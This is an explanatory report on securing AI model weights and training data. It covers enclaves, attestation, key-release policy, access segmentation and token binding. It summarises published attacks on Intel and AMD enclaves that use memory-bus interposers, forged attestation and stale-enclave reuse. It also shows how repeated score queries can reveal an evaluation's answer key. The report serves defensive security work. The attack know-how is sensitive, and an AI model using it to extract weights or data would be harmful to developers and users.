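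NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* adds a nonce to the procedure, a fresh random number that the verifier sends and the signed evidence must include. The nonce prevents anyone from reusing an old response and ensures that the evidence describes the machine's current state. Even without a nonce, a thief would gain little from reusing an old document in the reference design, because the KMS would encrypt the data key to a public key whose private half the thief never had. NVIDIA's verifier also rejects unexpected firmware and disabled security features.

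Attestation typically happens only once, at startup, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*. This avoids delaying each request to the model, but it means withdrawing approval from a program does not remove the data key from enclaves already running it. The developer has to shut those down separately.

### Extending the protection to AI chips

Large models run mostly on accelerators, such as graphics processing units (GPUs), which have their own memory. An enclave that covered only the server's main processor (CPU) would stop protecting the weights as soon as they moved to a GPU.

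Some accelerators have native support, meaning that they provide isolation, encryption and attestation themselves. The KMS could release the data key directly to such an accelerator, and the CPU would handle only ciphertext. NVIDIA's H100 (Hopper generation) and later Blackwell chips have native support but also need an enclave on the CPU. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) specifies Intel or AMD processors that can isolate a whole virtual machine. The CPU enclave decrypts the weights, re-encrypts them for the GPU and places the ciphertext in a "bounce buffer", unprotected memory that both chips can reach. The GPU then copies the ciphertext into its protected memory and decrypts it. If the CPU, the GPU and any switch between them support it, a direct encrypted link can replace the buffer.

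A KMS should check both the CPU and the GPU before releasing a key. Intel considers checking the GPU alone less secure because the GPU relies on the CPU enclave to establish trust and manage the flow of data. A genuine GPU could pass such a check in a server with an unprotected CPU, where an administrator could read the weights on their way to the GPU. *TDX+C-GPU EAR profile* (Kostal, 2026), a draft specification for Microsoft's Azure cloud, also requires proof that the CPU, virtual machine and GPUs belong together. Without that proof, a thief might combine evidence from a protected CPU with evidence from a GPU in another machine.

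Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two forms of bridging for accelerators without native enclave support. In the first, the CPU or hypervisor lets only the enclave reach the accelerator. In the second, the developer treats the entire virtual machine, including the accelerator, as the enclave. The weights travel between the chips unencrypted, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic call the approach "not airtight". The second form is simpler, but it brings an operating system and its services inside the boundary, where a flaw in any of them could expose the weights.

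The imaginary developer's 2 TB of weights would need many GPUs, which exchange data over fast links. Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave these links out of their design. NVIDIA's Blackwell systems can encrypt the data on these links across up to eight GPUs. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes a newer system, Vera Rubin NVL72, that puts 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs inside one protected domain.

### Who can read what

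NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists what each party may see when a developer's model runs on servers that someone else operates. SpaceXAI, which develops the Grok models, works with Dell and uses NVIDIA's protection to supply models that businesses run on their own premises. The table simplifies NVIDIA's list.

| Party | Controls | Should not have access to |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The weights, the enclave's software and the key-release policy | The customer's infrastructure, stored data and logs |
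| Customer | Its own data, its approved users and what the service may log | Readable weights and model keys |
| Server operator | The machines, firmware, storage and network | Readable weights, model keys and the running model's memory |
| Application developer | The user interface and the handling of prompts | Readable weights and model keys |
| Key-release authority | The KMS and the list of approved measurements | Administration of the servers |

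The key-release authority is the obvious target for a thief because NVIDIA has to trust it to apply the policy correctly. NVIDIA says the design does not protect against a compromised key-release administrator, malicious or vulnerable code inside the enclave, applications that log users' data, physical attacks, or side channels (leaks through signals such as timing or power use). The server operator can still switch the machine off.

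Enclaves can also hide users' prompts from the company running the model, which gives developers a commercial reason to adopt them. The forum post *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* points out that a thief would then have to break the same protections to get either the weights or users' queries. It puts the chance at about 70% that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch such services by mid-2027. Anthropic says that securing model weights is one of its two main reasons for working on the technology.

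In October 2026, NVIDIA launched a version called Confidential Bare Metal, which lets frontier developers run models on dedicated servers at outside cloud companies, according to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026). ("Bare metal" means a physical server that isn't divided into virtual machines.) It keeps out the company that owns the servers, but NVIDIA says the developer's own host software and administrators "remain trusted", so it offers little protection against a thief who has stolen one of those administrators' passwords. CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out AI chips, plans to introduce NVIDIA's latest protection on bare-metal servers first and extend it to other arrangements later.

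### Checking the approved code

Attestation shows which program is running, but not whether that program leaks data it should protect. If the approved program contained a line that sent the decrypted weights over the network, its measurement would still match and the KMS would release the key. So someone has to examine the source code before approving it.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a generic program that can load and run many models, so that it needs few changes. It must not contain any of the developer's secrets, because anyone who copies the program could extract them. For the surrounding software, the configuration in NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* disables remote login and has no root shell, a command line with full powers over the system. With either of these, a person could log in to an approved enclave and copy the weights.

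Servers run a compiled version of the source code, so a thief who controls the build server can add a leak during compilation that a review of the source would miss. A reproducible build, which always produces the same file from the same source, lets the developer detect this. Two teams build the program on separate machines and compare the results, and any difference shows that something went wrong in one of the builds. Ordinary builds often differ for harmless reasons, such as a date stamp, so the developer has to remove these differences from every step, including packaging the finished enclave.

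If a build can't be made reproducible, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest using analysis tools to compare the compiled program with its source, or adopting a program that outsiders have already checked. They also recommend vetting the build tools. Comparing two builds won't expose a corrupted compiler if both teams used it. They cite a 2016 talk in which Aumasson and Merino showed that a set of enclave build tools was downloaded over an unencrypted connection, so an attacker on the network could have replaced them.

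Pattern Labs and Anthropic want every party to be able to audit the source code, while NVIDIA says the parties can usually rely on signed software and measured builds, with source review for high-assurance uses. In NVIDIA's design, relying on these adds little risk to the weights, because the model provider supplies the software that handles them. The customer takes more risk, since the customer can tell from a signature who made the software but not what it does with the customer's data.

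### The argument in four premises

The argument that an enclave keeps weights from a thief with a stolen credential has four premises:

1. The hardware truthfully reports which code is running and keeps that code's memory isolated.
2. The thief cannot use the stolen credential to change the key-release policy.
3. The approved code never outputs the weights.
4. No readable copy of the weights exists elsewhere.

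If all four are true, and the encryption and the KMS are sound, the thief cannot get the weights, even with a stolen credential that carries permission to decrypt. This is an improvement on encryption alone because that permission works only from inside an approved program.

Ensuring that no other copies exist may be the hardest condition to meet, since training normally leaves readable weights outside any enclave. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest either securing the training servers as well as possible and destroying the readable copy once an encrypted one exists, or training the model inside an enclave from the start. Both options also prevent the developer's own staff from opening the weights file, so researchers who study a model's internal workings would need to use approved programs.

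The table shows what a thief would get from three credentials, assuming that the server runs the model in a protected virtual machine.

| Stolen credential | Ordinary server and KMS | Enclave, if all four premises hold |
|---|---|---|
| Login of an engineer who may decrypt the weights | Readable weights | Encrypted weights, plus the model's answers if the login can start or query the enclave |
| Storage key | Encrypted weights | Encrypted weights |
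| Host administrator's password | Readable weights from memory | Encrypted data, the timing and volume of traffic, and the ability to switch the model off |

The engineer's login may still be valuable to the thief. If it allows the thief to start the approved program, the KMS will release the data key to that enclave as designed, and the thief can query the model. The thief can't copy the weights this way, but could collect answers for distillation. To prevent this, the developer can restrict which accounts may start the approved program and have the program accept questions only from authorised users.

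Enclaves add no protection against a stolen storage key, because ordinary encryption already protects the file. They help most when someone steals a host administrator's password, which on an ordinary server could expose all 2 TB. Anyone with that password may still be able to read users' prompts if the service decrypts them before passing them to the enclave. None of this applies to Confidential Bare Metal, which trusts the developer's own host administrators.

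Someone who steals all three credentials still gets only the encrypted weights and whatever use of the model those credentials allow. In practice, one account may carry several kinds of permission, and this protection fails if the engineer or host administrator can also edit the KMS policy.

### Data that people need to read

Weights suit this design because hardly anyone needs to look at them. NVIDIA says its enclaves can also protect training data, which makes sense for automated jobs. The imaginary developer could approve one program for cleaning its 5,000 shards and another for training on them. Someone who stole a login for either job could not then use an unapproved program to decrypt the shards. But each change to a program's code changes its measurement, so somebody has to approve the program again. That is manageable for a model loader that rarely changes, but awkward for researchers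 who revise their data-processing code every day.

Researchers also need to read samples of the data to find errors. An approved viewer could show them some documents without giving them the data key. If it showed each user at most 100 documents an hour, averaging 10 KB each, a thief with a researcher's login could read about 500 MB in three weeks, or roughly a millionth of the training set. The limit protects the collection as a whole, but not any particular document that the thief can search for. Ordinary access rules in the viewer's code, not the enclave, determine which documents a researcher may see.

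If only the marking program may unwrap the data key for an evaluation's answers, running that program in an enclave also hides the answers from the server's administrators. But the total score can still reveal the answers to someone who submits many responses. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions with four options each, and the program reports the exact number correct. A thief can answer A to everything, then change one answer at a time and see whether the score rises, falls or stays the same. Each question takes at most two changes, so 2,001 submissions are enough to reveal the whole answer key. This works even though the program runs exactly as approved and never outputs an answer. The developer can make it much harder by limiting submissions and rounding scores.

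Enclaves also let an outside organisation test a model without showing the developer its questions or receiving the weights. The tester checks the enclave's attestation and encrypts the questions to the enclave's public key. The enclave runs the model on them and returns encrypted answers that only the tester can read. RAND's reading list *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* includes a paper on attestable audits and another on attesting statistical properties of training data.

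Like proxy re-encryption, an enclave cannot protect results once the tester has decrypted them, or a final score once a manager has read it.

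## How enclave protection can fail

An enclave protects model weights only if the hardware is sound, the thief can't change the key-release policy, the approved code doesn't leak the weights, and no readable copy exists elsewhere. Between October 2025 and September 2026, researchers repeatedly broke the hardware protections on Intel and AMD servers. The other three conditions depend mostly on how carefully the developer works.

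### Reading encrypted memory

A processor encrypts an enclave's data before sending it to the server's memory modules, so someone who taps the connection sees only ciphertext. On current servers this encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext until the key changes. An eavesdropper can therefore tell when a value repeats at an address. If an address only ever contains "yes" or "no", someone who works out which ciphertext means "yes" can read that address from then on without the key.

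TEE.fail, an attack published in October 2025, exploits this. The researchers fitted an interposer, a small circuit board, between a memory module and its slot, and recorded the ciphertext passing through. In *Poster*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report that their attack worked on Intel's fifth-generation Xeon processors and AMD's Zen 5. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000. The researchers built theirs for under $1,000 with second-hand equipment, tweezers and simple soldering irons.

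The attacker must open the server and control its operating system. The researchers modified the system's kernel to steer the data they wanted through the one memory channel they could watch. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, quotes a description of a three-minute attack, while a forum post, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, gives the time as 15 minutes.

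On the Intel machine, the researchers extracted the key used to certify its attestation keys, even though the machine was up to date and counted as fully trusted. They could then create their own attestation keys and sign any report. On AMD hardware, they extracted signing keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine. AMD's newest chips hide ciphertext from the server's own software, but not from someone reading the signals on the wires.

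Random encryption, which produces different ciphertext at each write, would prevent this kind of eavesdropping. Intel's older enclaves for PCs had it, but they protected at most 512 MB of memory, and Intel switched to deterministic encryption to reach 1 TB. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel says it can't change the encryption on existing processors with an update. Sakurai (2026) concludes in *TEE Anchor* that waiting for a robust hardware fix is not realistic as of 2026.

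### Attacks before and since

Two attacks on older DDR4 memory appeared shortly before TEE.fail, which works on the newer DDR5. WireTap, by some of the same researchers, also recorded ciphertext passively. Battering RAM changed what the processor read, using an interposer that behaves normally at first and then redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls (The Hacker News, 2025). KU Leuven, where some of its inventors work, puts the cost at under 50 euros and says the attack gets past the fixes Intel and AMD made after the team's 2024 BadRAM attack.

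DDR5 blocks the redirection trick, but in September 2026 a team that included some of the same researchers found another. Server enclaves lack "freshness", meaning the processor can decrypt what it reads but cannot check that it is the latest version. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes an interposer, built with $159 of parts, that drops selected writes to memory, so the processor goes on using old data that the attacker prepared. Someone has to visit the server once, briefly, to install the device, but the rest of the attack runs in software.

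On Intel's TDX, which protects whole virtual machines, the team used DDRop to do two things that matter for weights:

- They switched a victim's virtual machine into debug mode, copied its memory in readable form, then restored the original settings. Each attempt had a 50% chance of setting the debug flag.
- They started a virtual machine of their own and overwrote its measurement with that of a trusted program. The hardware then signed a valid report containing the false measurement.

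Intel's optional "cryptographic integrity" mode prevents the debug-mode attack but not the false measurement. DDRop had a more limited effect on AMD's confidential computing technology, SEV-SNP, than on Intel's, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

Two attacks on SEV-SNP in 2026 needed no physical access. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes one from April, in which malicious motherboard firmware skips a step that should lock the chip's memory routing during startup. The host can then read protected memory and forge attestation reports. The attack succeeded every time, and AMD has issued firmware updates to counter it.

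The other, from May, recovers a secret that updates are supposed to protect. AMD's chips derive their attestation keys from a permanent root seed by hashing it repeatedly, with fewer rounds for newer firmware. In simplified form, the key for version *v* comes from hashing the seed 255 − *v* times. An attacker who breaks version 10 gets the value after 245 hashes. To impersonate version 12, they would need the value after 243 hashes, and nobody knows how to reverse a good hash function. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the root seed itself from AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP, which let them forge reports for any firmware version. The attack assumes full control of the host, including the ability to install old firmware, which an administrator can often do remotely.

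| Attack | Enclave technology | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX, DDR4 | Physical |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, DDR4 | Physical |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, DDR5 | Physical, plus the operating system |
| Fabricked (2026) | AMD SEV-SNP | The host's software and firmware |
| Root seed extraction (2026) | AMD SEV-SNP on EPYC Milan | The host's software and firmware |
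| DDRop (2026) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, DDR5 | Brief physical visit, plus the host's software |

None of these interposers taps a GPU's memory, where most of a running model's weights are. But in NVIDIA's current designs, the data key still passes through the main processor's enclave, and a thief who already has the encrypted weights needs only that key to read them.

### Are physical attacks the vendors' problem?

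Intel and AMD say their products do not promise to stop these physical attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations for TEE.fail. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors as affected and leaves the company's position unchanged. Intel declined to list the two DDR4 attacks in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, citing a 2021 paper in which it had described the limits of its memory encryption.

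Schneier replied that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". Rob Stubbs, a reader, disagreed in a comment on the same post, arguing that enclaves mainly protect data from malicious software on the same machine, and that full physical protection would need tamper-resistant casings like those of hardware security modules.

The vendors' exclusion of physical attacks is consistent with their technical documents, but many customers buy enclaves so that they don't have to trust the server's operator, who always has physical access. For AI developers, the exclusion matters most at SL4 and SL5, the top two levels of RAND's security scale. Pattern Labs and Anthropic interpret RAND as requiring enclaves at those levels to protect against physical attacks. Intel's and AMD's server enclaves do not appear to meet that requirement.

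### A stolen attestation key

Once TEE.fail could forge Intel reports, it passed NVIDIA's attestation check while running a language-model interface with no enclave protection. It presented a genuine attestation from a GPU in a different computer, so it did not need to break the GPU. The draft specification for Azure is meant to catch such mixing by requiring proof that the processor and GPUs belong together, but a thief who can forge the processor's report may be able to forge part of that proof too.

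An attestation key is a credential like any other signing key. A thief who has one and wants the imaginary developer's weights can forge a report that the approved program is running, include their own public key and sign it. The KMS finds a valid signature and the right measurement, and returns the data key encrypted to the thief's public key. The thief still needs the encrypted weights, and a login if the policy requires one. But the thief can get the attestation key from a server they bought and took apart at home, which guards at the developer's data centre can't prevent.

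The processor's manufacturer can revoke the certificate behind a stolen key, and any KMS that checks the revocation list will then refuse reports signed with that key. But someone has to notice the theft first, which is difficult because a forged report looks genuine. Sakurai adds that a manufacturer may take time to act after being told that a machine is compromised. The thief can also buy another server and extract another key.

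Accepting only known machines is more effective. Each chip has a unique identifier, and the manufacturer's certificate ties the chip's attestation key to it. A developer with 3,000 servers can set its KMS to accept only those 3,000 identifiers. The KMS then refuses a key extracted from the thief's own server, because that key is tied to an identifier that isn't on the list. In Sakurai's version, the organisation that owns the machines signs a certificate for each chip and can withdraw it without waiting for the manufacturer. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds in tests on Intel machines.

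Several similar schemes exist. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) sets out Intel's format for a signed statement that a machine belongs to a named owner. The format covers only Intel processors. AMD lets cloud companies use company-specific attestation keys, but Sakurai doubts that other organisations can get them. The Proof of Cloud Alliance keeps a shared register that links chips to locations, and adds a machine only after a majority vote of its members.

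A list of chips doesn't help if the thief reaches a machine on it. DDRop makes a genuine, listed server sign a false measurement. An administrator who extracts the root seed from a listed EPYC Milan server can forge that server's reports from anywhere, so a cautious developer would leave that generation off the list. Someone might also extract a key from a server before it reaches the data centre. Sakurai suggests that the owner reset the machine's attestation data when installing it, if the processor allows this.

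Attestation without proof of location also puts at risk the data that outsiders send to an enclave. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on work led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, which found that a user can check a legitimate enclave but end up connected to a compromised machine. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. An outside tester who sends secret questions to a model in an enclave could expose them this way. Sakurai argues that checking the machine's owner would help here too, since the compromised machine would probably not be on the list.

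### When the approved code is at fault

Anyone who can edit the KMS policy can delete the attestation requirement, even if the hardware is perfect. A thief without that access may look for a flaw in the approved code.

An enclave has to read data from outside, including the encrypted weights, users' prompts, KMS replies and answers to network look-ups. All of it passes through software that the thief may control. If the approved program reserves space for a 1,000-character field and doesn't check the length, a longer message could overwrite part of the program's memory and make it run the sender's instructions inside the enclave, where the weights are readable. The measurement would still match, because it describes the program as it was loaded.

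Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore recommend including as little as possible in the enclave, by starting from an empty system image and adding only the libraries the program needs. This is hard for a program that runs AI models, because it usually depends on large libraries such as PyTorch, and a bug in any of them may be enough to break the enclave's protection. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also warn that the list of outside services an enclave may contact easily becomes outdated as the program changes.

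Developers need a debug mode to find errors, but it removes the enclave's protection. If the KMS releases the data key to an enclave in debug mode, an administrator can watch the program and copy the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic add that if weights can be decrypted in such an enclave, they can probably be decrypted outside one too. The policy has to reject debug mode explicitly, and engineers can test with a worthless model.

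A thief may also add a flaw while the developer is writing or building the program. If the thief uses a programmer's computer to add malicious code to the source, comparing two independent builds won't reveal it, because both builds will include it. The developer would need a second person to review each change. The comparison also fails if both teams created their build machines from the same infected template, so the developer would need to set up the machines separately.

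### Old enclaves that still work

Programs with known flaws can remain dangerous long after the developer has replaced them. Suppose the developer approves version 1 of its model loader in January, finds a serious parsing bug in June and approves version 2. It keeps version 1 on the approved list for a few weeks so that servers can switch over gradually, then forgets to remove it. A thief with a suitable login can then start version 1, let it obtain the data key, and then exploit the bug.

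Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an attack they call "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave", in which a thief runs an old, vulnerable enclave program that is still approved. The thief needs only a copy of the program file, which is usually not secret, rather than a server still running it. A developer that released a new version every month for two years and never removed any would have 24 approved measurements. If all 24 versions contained the same library bug, removing only the latest measurement would leave 23 vulnerable versions approved.

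The remedy is to give each approval an expiry date, so that if the developer forgets to act, a server stops instead of the weights being exposed. The server can stop at an awkward moment, and expiry makes it harder to return to an earlier version if the new one breaks. The developer must still shut down any enclaves already running the old program.

### Checkpoints, backups and research copies

An enclave protects only the copy of the weights inside it and the encrypted files it loads. Developers normally have many other copies of the weights by the time they start using an enclave.

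Training programs save checkpoints, copies of the weights at regular intervals, so that a crash doesn't waste weeks of work. If the imaginary developer kept 100 checkpoints, they would take up 200 TB. A thief could take the last checkpoint before the final version and probably get a model almost as good as the final one. Backup systems may copy the checkpoints elsewhere and keep them after someone deletes the originals. Researchers make further copies to study the model's internal workings or adapt it to a new task. They may also compress the model from 16 bits per parameter to 4, which shrinks the trillion parameters to 500 GB and often yields a copy that works nearly as well.

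A thief can avoid the enclave by stealing any readable copy of the model kept outside it. If only ordinary file permissions protect that copy, one researcher's login might be enough. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say insecure backups can defeat a confidential system, but their design covers only running the model, not the rest of its lifecycle.

Encrypting each checkpoint as the training program writes it would put the file under the KMS policy from the start. The developer also needs a list of every readable copy and someone responsible for deleting them. Once those copies are gone, the developer cannot recover the model if the wrapping key is lost.

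### Can data-centre staff reach Claude's weights?

Claude runs in data centres owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also develop AI models. The 2025 version of Anthropic's security policy aimed to protect model weights from corporate espionage teams but excluded "sophisticated insiders". In a public dispute over this promise, critics argued that a team at one of these companies, with a senior executive's backing, could get practically unlimited access to machines running Claude and take the weights. They thought this unlikely but said the promise covered it, because a cloud company's staff are not Anthropic's insiders.

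Anthropic's side replied that its protections also apply in cloud data centres, and that the threat the critics described was out of scope. This implies that people at a partner company can count as insiders. The critics objected that the exclusion would then cover thousands of people instead of perhaps a hundred. Anthropic's side responded by limiting "insiders" to people with authorised access to the weights. The promise therefore still covers theft by most data-centre staff, so it matters whether they could extract anything.

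Defenders of enclaves say that a cloud company's own staff could not break into them. Amazon designed its Nitro system so that its operators cannot log in to customers' machines, and an outside security company, NCC Group, reviewed that claim. Even a technician standing beside a server would have no account on it. Defenders add that a cloud company caught stealing from a customer would face prosecution and enormous commercial damage. Critics answer that attackers with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of success.

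Research since 2025 supports the critics on the hardware in general, though the published tests cover Intel and AMD technologies, not Nitro. Reviewing who can log in is also little help in assessing the risk from someone who attaches a device to the memory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic themselves write that outsiders find such restrictions on operators difficult to verify, and that a provider essentially has access to a KMS it runs. But most individual employees would struggle to carry out such an attack, because they would have to find the right server, install an interposer unnoticed and control the host's software. That normally takes several people or help from management. Anthropic doesn't publish enough detail to show how much of this its own arrangements would stop. Its policy has since changed, so the argument over the word "insider" is partly historical.

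### Which thieves an enclave stops

Enclaves are most useful against remote thieves with stolen logins. The table covers the case where a thief has copied the encrypted weights but cannot edit the policy, and no readable copy of the weights exists elsewhere.

| Thief | Can the thief get the weights? |
|---|---|
| Remote, with a login that may decrypt | No, if the policy requires attestation and approves only sound code |
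| The same thief, with an attestation key from their own server | Yes, unless the KMS accepts only known machines |
| Remote, with control of the host's software and firmware | Not on hardware without a known flaw; yes on some AMD servers |
| Technician who can open a listed server and control its software | Probably, on current Intel servers |
| Cloud company acting as a whole | Probably, if it is determined and runs the KMS as well |

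De Meulemeester and colleagues list people who might open a server, including rogue technicians, anyone who handles the equipment on its way to the data centre, and authorities that compel access. A developer has to rely on locks, guards and inspection of new hardware for protection against them. The forum post that timed TEE.fail at 15 minutes describes armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of access control at Google's data centres. These measures keep strangers out, but they don't protect a developer from Google. A developer that wants protection from its cloud provider may have to run its most sensitive models in a building it controls, as the SL5 Standard's "Weight Enclave" would allow.

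## Access segmentation: limiting how far one credential reaches

Many people have to read training data and evaluation results, so enclaves protect these less well than they protect weights. A thief who steals one person's login can read whatever that person can. Access segmentation limits the damage by dividing data, systems and permissions into compartments, so that one credential opens only a few of them.

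Segmentation needs no new cryptography. The hard part is determining what a thief can reach by using one stolen credential to get others.

### Five ways to divide access

A developer can divide access by data, network, role, time or device.

| Divided by | Example of a rule | What a thief with a stolen login can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Data | A job that cleans web text can read web text but not licensed books | Read the web text |
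| Network | Machines that run evaluations have no connection to the training-data storage | Read what is on the network the login works on |
| Role | The evaluation team can read test results, and data engineers cannot | Read everything the role covers, including files the login's owner never opens |
| Time | Permission to read a dataset ends after eight hours | Read the dataset until then |
| Device | The storage accepts logins only from company laptops | Read the data from a company laptop the thief controls |

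Dividing data and roles reduces how much a stolen credential can access, and time limits reduce how long a thief can use it. Network and device rules require the thief to break into an approved network or device first, but they don't reduce what the credential can access or how long it works.

These rules add the most protection when different systems enforce them. As with two-person approval, a thief who takes over a shared login provider defeats every rule that provider enforces, but a missing network connection would still stop the thief.

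### Least privilege

Least privilege means giving each person and program only the access their work requires. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that only individuals who need access to the weights should have it, and only for as long as they need it. The rule covers buildings and computing clusters as well as software. The paper treats least privilege as the first line of defence because data collection and model training involve many teams, so many people end up with access to the weights.

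*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) also lists least privilege as a safeguard for weights and suggests role-based access control, which assigns permissions to jobs rather than individuals. It warns that authorised people, such as outside researchers or testers, can pass the weights on without permission. Least privilege reduces how many people could do this but doesn't stop those who still have access.

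Permissions also tend to accumulate. Suppose the imaginary developer divides its 5,000 shards into 50 compartments, each holding 100 shards (10 TB). Each quarter, an engineer needs five compartments they haven't used before. If nobody removes the old permissions, the engineer's login will open 40 compartments (400 TB) after two years, although their current work needs only five (50 TB).

Developers' public promises to segment access can be vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's promise of "internal compartmentalization" of its training environments, code and parameters. The evaluators gave that developer 0% for quantitative containment thresholds because it had stated none. A rule that no job's credential may open more than 2% of the training data, for example, would be much easier to check.

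### Tokens that expire

On most systems, a person or program logs in once, receives a token and sends it with each later request instead of a password. An ordinary token is a bearer token, which works for anyone who has it.

An expiry time limits how long a stolen credential works. At 1 gigabit per second, copying one 10 TB compartment takes 22 hours. A thief with a one-hour token can copy at most 450 GB, less than a twentieth of the compartment. A 30-day token lasts long enough to copy all of it. Like a rate limit, an expiry time does very little to protect evaluation results.

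Many systems also issue a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that a program exchanges for new access tokens so that its user need not log in every hour. A thief who steals the refresh token can keep renewing access. One defence, which *NEBULA* (2026) turns into a detailed specification, is to replace the refresh token each time someone uses it and watch for old ones:

1. A program sends refresh token A and receives a new access token and refresh token B. Token A stops working.
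2. A thief who has copied B uses it first and receives C.
3. The real program later sends B. The server has already accepted B once, so two parties must have had it.
4. The server can't tell which of them is the thief, so it cancels every token that came from the same login. The real user has to log in again.

*NEBULA* traces the idea to an older design for the cookies that keep people logged in to websites. The method works only if the real program reconnects. If a thief takes the token from a laptop whose owner is away for two weeks, nobody sends B again until the owner returns.

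### Tokens tied to one machine

A bound token works only with a private key that stays on one device, so a copy of the token alone is useless elsewhere. A common method is DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), an extension to OAuth, a widely used standard for issuing tokens. *Auditable Session Admission for Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (2026) adopts it in a design that lets several organisations train a model together. A request for shard 421 would work roughly like this:

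1. The job's machine creates a key pair, and the login server writes a fingerprint of the public key into the job's token.
2. The machine uses its private key to sign a short statement containing the operation, the address of the shard, the time and a number it has never used before. If the request has other content, the statement includes a hash of it.
3. The storage server checks that the signature is valid, that the signing key matches the fingerprint in the token, and that the statement describes this request.

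A thief who copies the token can't sign new statements. A thief who also copies an old signed statement gains very little, because that statement covers only shard 421 and the server can reject a number it has already received.

The private key has to be harder to copy than the token. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a proposal for tying AI agents' credentials to hardware, describes a 2025 incident in which malicious versions of Nx, a tool for building software, harvested 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines. Any program on those machines could read the tokens and keys stored on disk, so a binding key in an ordinary file would have been just as exposed. A developer should therefore keep the key in a security chip that signs with it but never releases it. The main drawback is the work of managing these keys. *NEBULA* notes that current OAuth security guidance accepts either binding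 refresh tokens or replacing them and detecting reuse of the old ones, and a developer can also do both.

Binding a credential to a machine's chip doesn't stop a thief who acts from the compromised machine, because the chip signs whatever the machine's software sends it, whether the employee or the thief is in control.

A theft from Microsoft in 2021 illustrates the difference. The US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) says Microsoft had bought Affirmed Networks and given one of its engineers a corporate login. Microsoft believes the hacking group Storm-0558 had already compromised the engineer's computer. The group captured a token there and reused it to enter Microsoft's network as the engineer. The board says that binding tokens to specific requests or sessions can eliminate token theft and replay. Binding could have made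 the copied token useless on the group's own machines, but the group could still have sent requests from the engineer's computer. Microsoft would have had a better chance of noticing the group there, and the group would have lost access whenever the computer was switched off.

*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) argues that binding restricts who may present a credential but doesn't establish whether the original request carried the necessary authority. Suppose Bob may not read a compartment of licensed books, but a shared data-cleaning service may. If Bob asks the service for a sample of the books and it doesn't check his permissions, it fetches the sample with its own correctly bound token. OAuth lets a token name both the user and the program acting for that user, so the storage server could check that both have permission.

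### Counting reach along chains

In the imaginary training set, each cleaning job has a token for one compartment. A thief who steals one token can read 100 shards (10 TB, or 2% of the data). But the jobs get their tokens from a scheduler, the program that decides which job runs on which machine. Even if the scheduler's login can't open any shards, a thief can use it to issue a token for every compartment and read all 500 TB.

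A credential's reach is therefore everything a thief can open by starting with it. If *D*(*c*) is the data that credential *c* opens directly, and *c₁*, *c₂* and so on are the credentials a thief can get by using *c*, then the reach of *c* is

*R*(*c*) = *D*(*c*) ∪ *R*(*c₁*) ∪ *R*(*c₂*) ∪ …,

where ∪ means combining the sets without counting anything twice. To work this out, the developer lists the stolen credential, adds every credential it leads to, does the same for each addition, and stops when nothing new appears. It then adds up the data that the listed credentials open.

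| Stolen credential | Opens directly | Leads to | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning job's token | 10 TB | Nothing | 10 TB |
| Login of an engineer who may start jobs in three compartments | Nothing | Three job tokens | 30 TB |
| Scheduler's login | Nothing | All 50 job tokens | 500 TB |
| Scheduler administrator's login | Nothing | The scheduler's login | 500 TB |
| Login to a code store where someone left the scheduler's password | Nothing | The scheduler's login | 500 TB |

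Four of these five credentials give no direct access to data, but three of those four can reach everything indirectly. A developer that reviewed each credential's permissions separately would probably rate the job token as the most sensitive in the table.

A stolen credential can also lead to others through the data it opens, since a 10 TB compartment could easily contain working credentials, as many public datasets on Hugging Face do. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an intruder got into part of the company's systems in July 2026 and reached several credentials used by its services and a limited set of internal datasets.

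The average reach of a credential is misleading when a thief can choose which one to steal. If the developer has 1,000 job tokens that each reach 10 TB and five logins that each reach 500 TB, the average is about 12 TB, but the thief will go after one of the five logins.

The developer can shorten these chains but not eliminate them. Five schedulers with ten compartments each would cut the reach of a scheduler's login to 100 TB, if no administrator runs all five. A separate token server could refuse tokens for unapproved jobs, but its administrator would then have the longest reach. Giving each shard its own data key has the same limitation, because someone must be able to grant permission to unwrap the keys.

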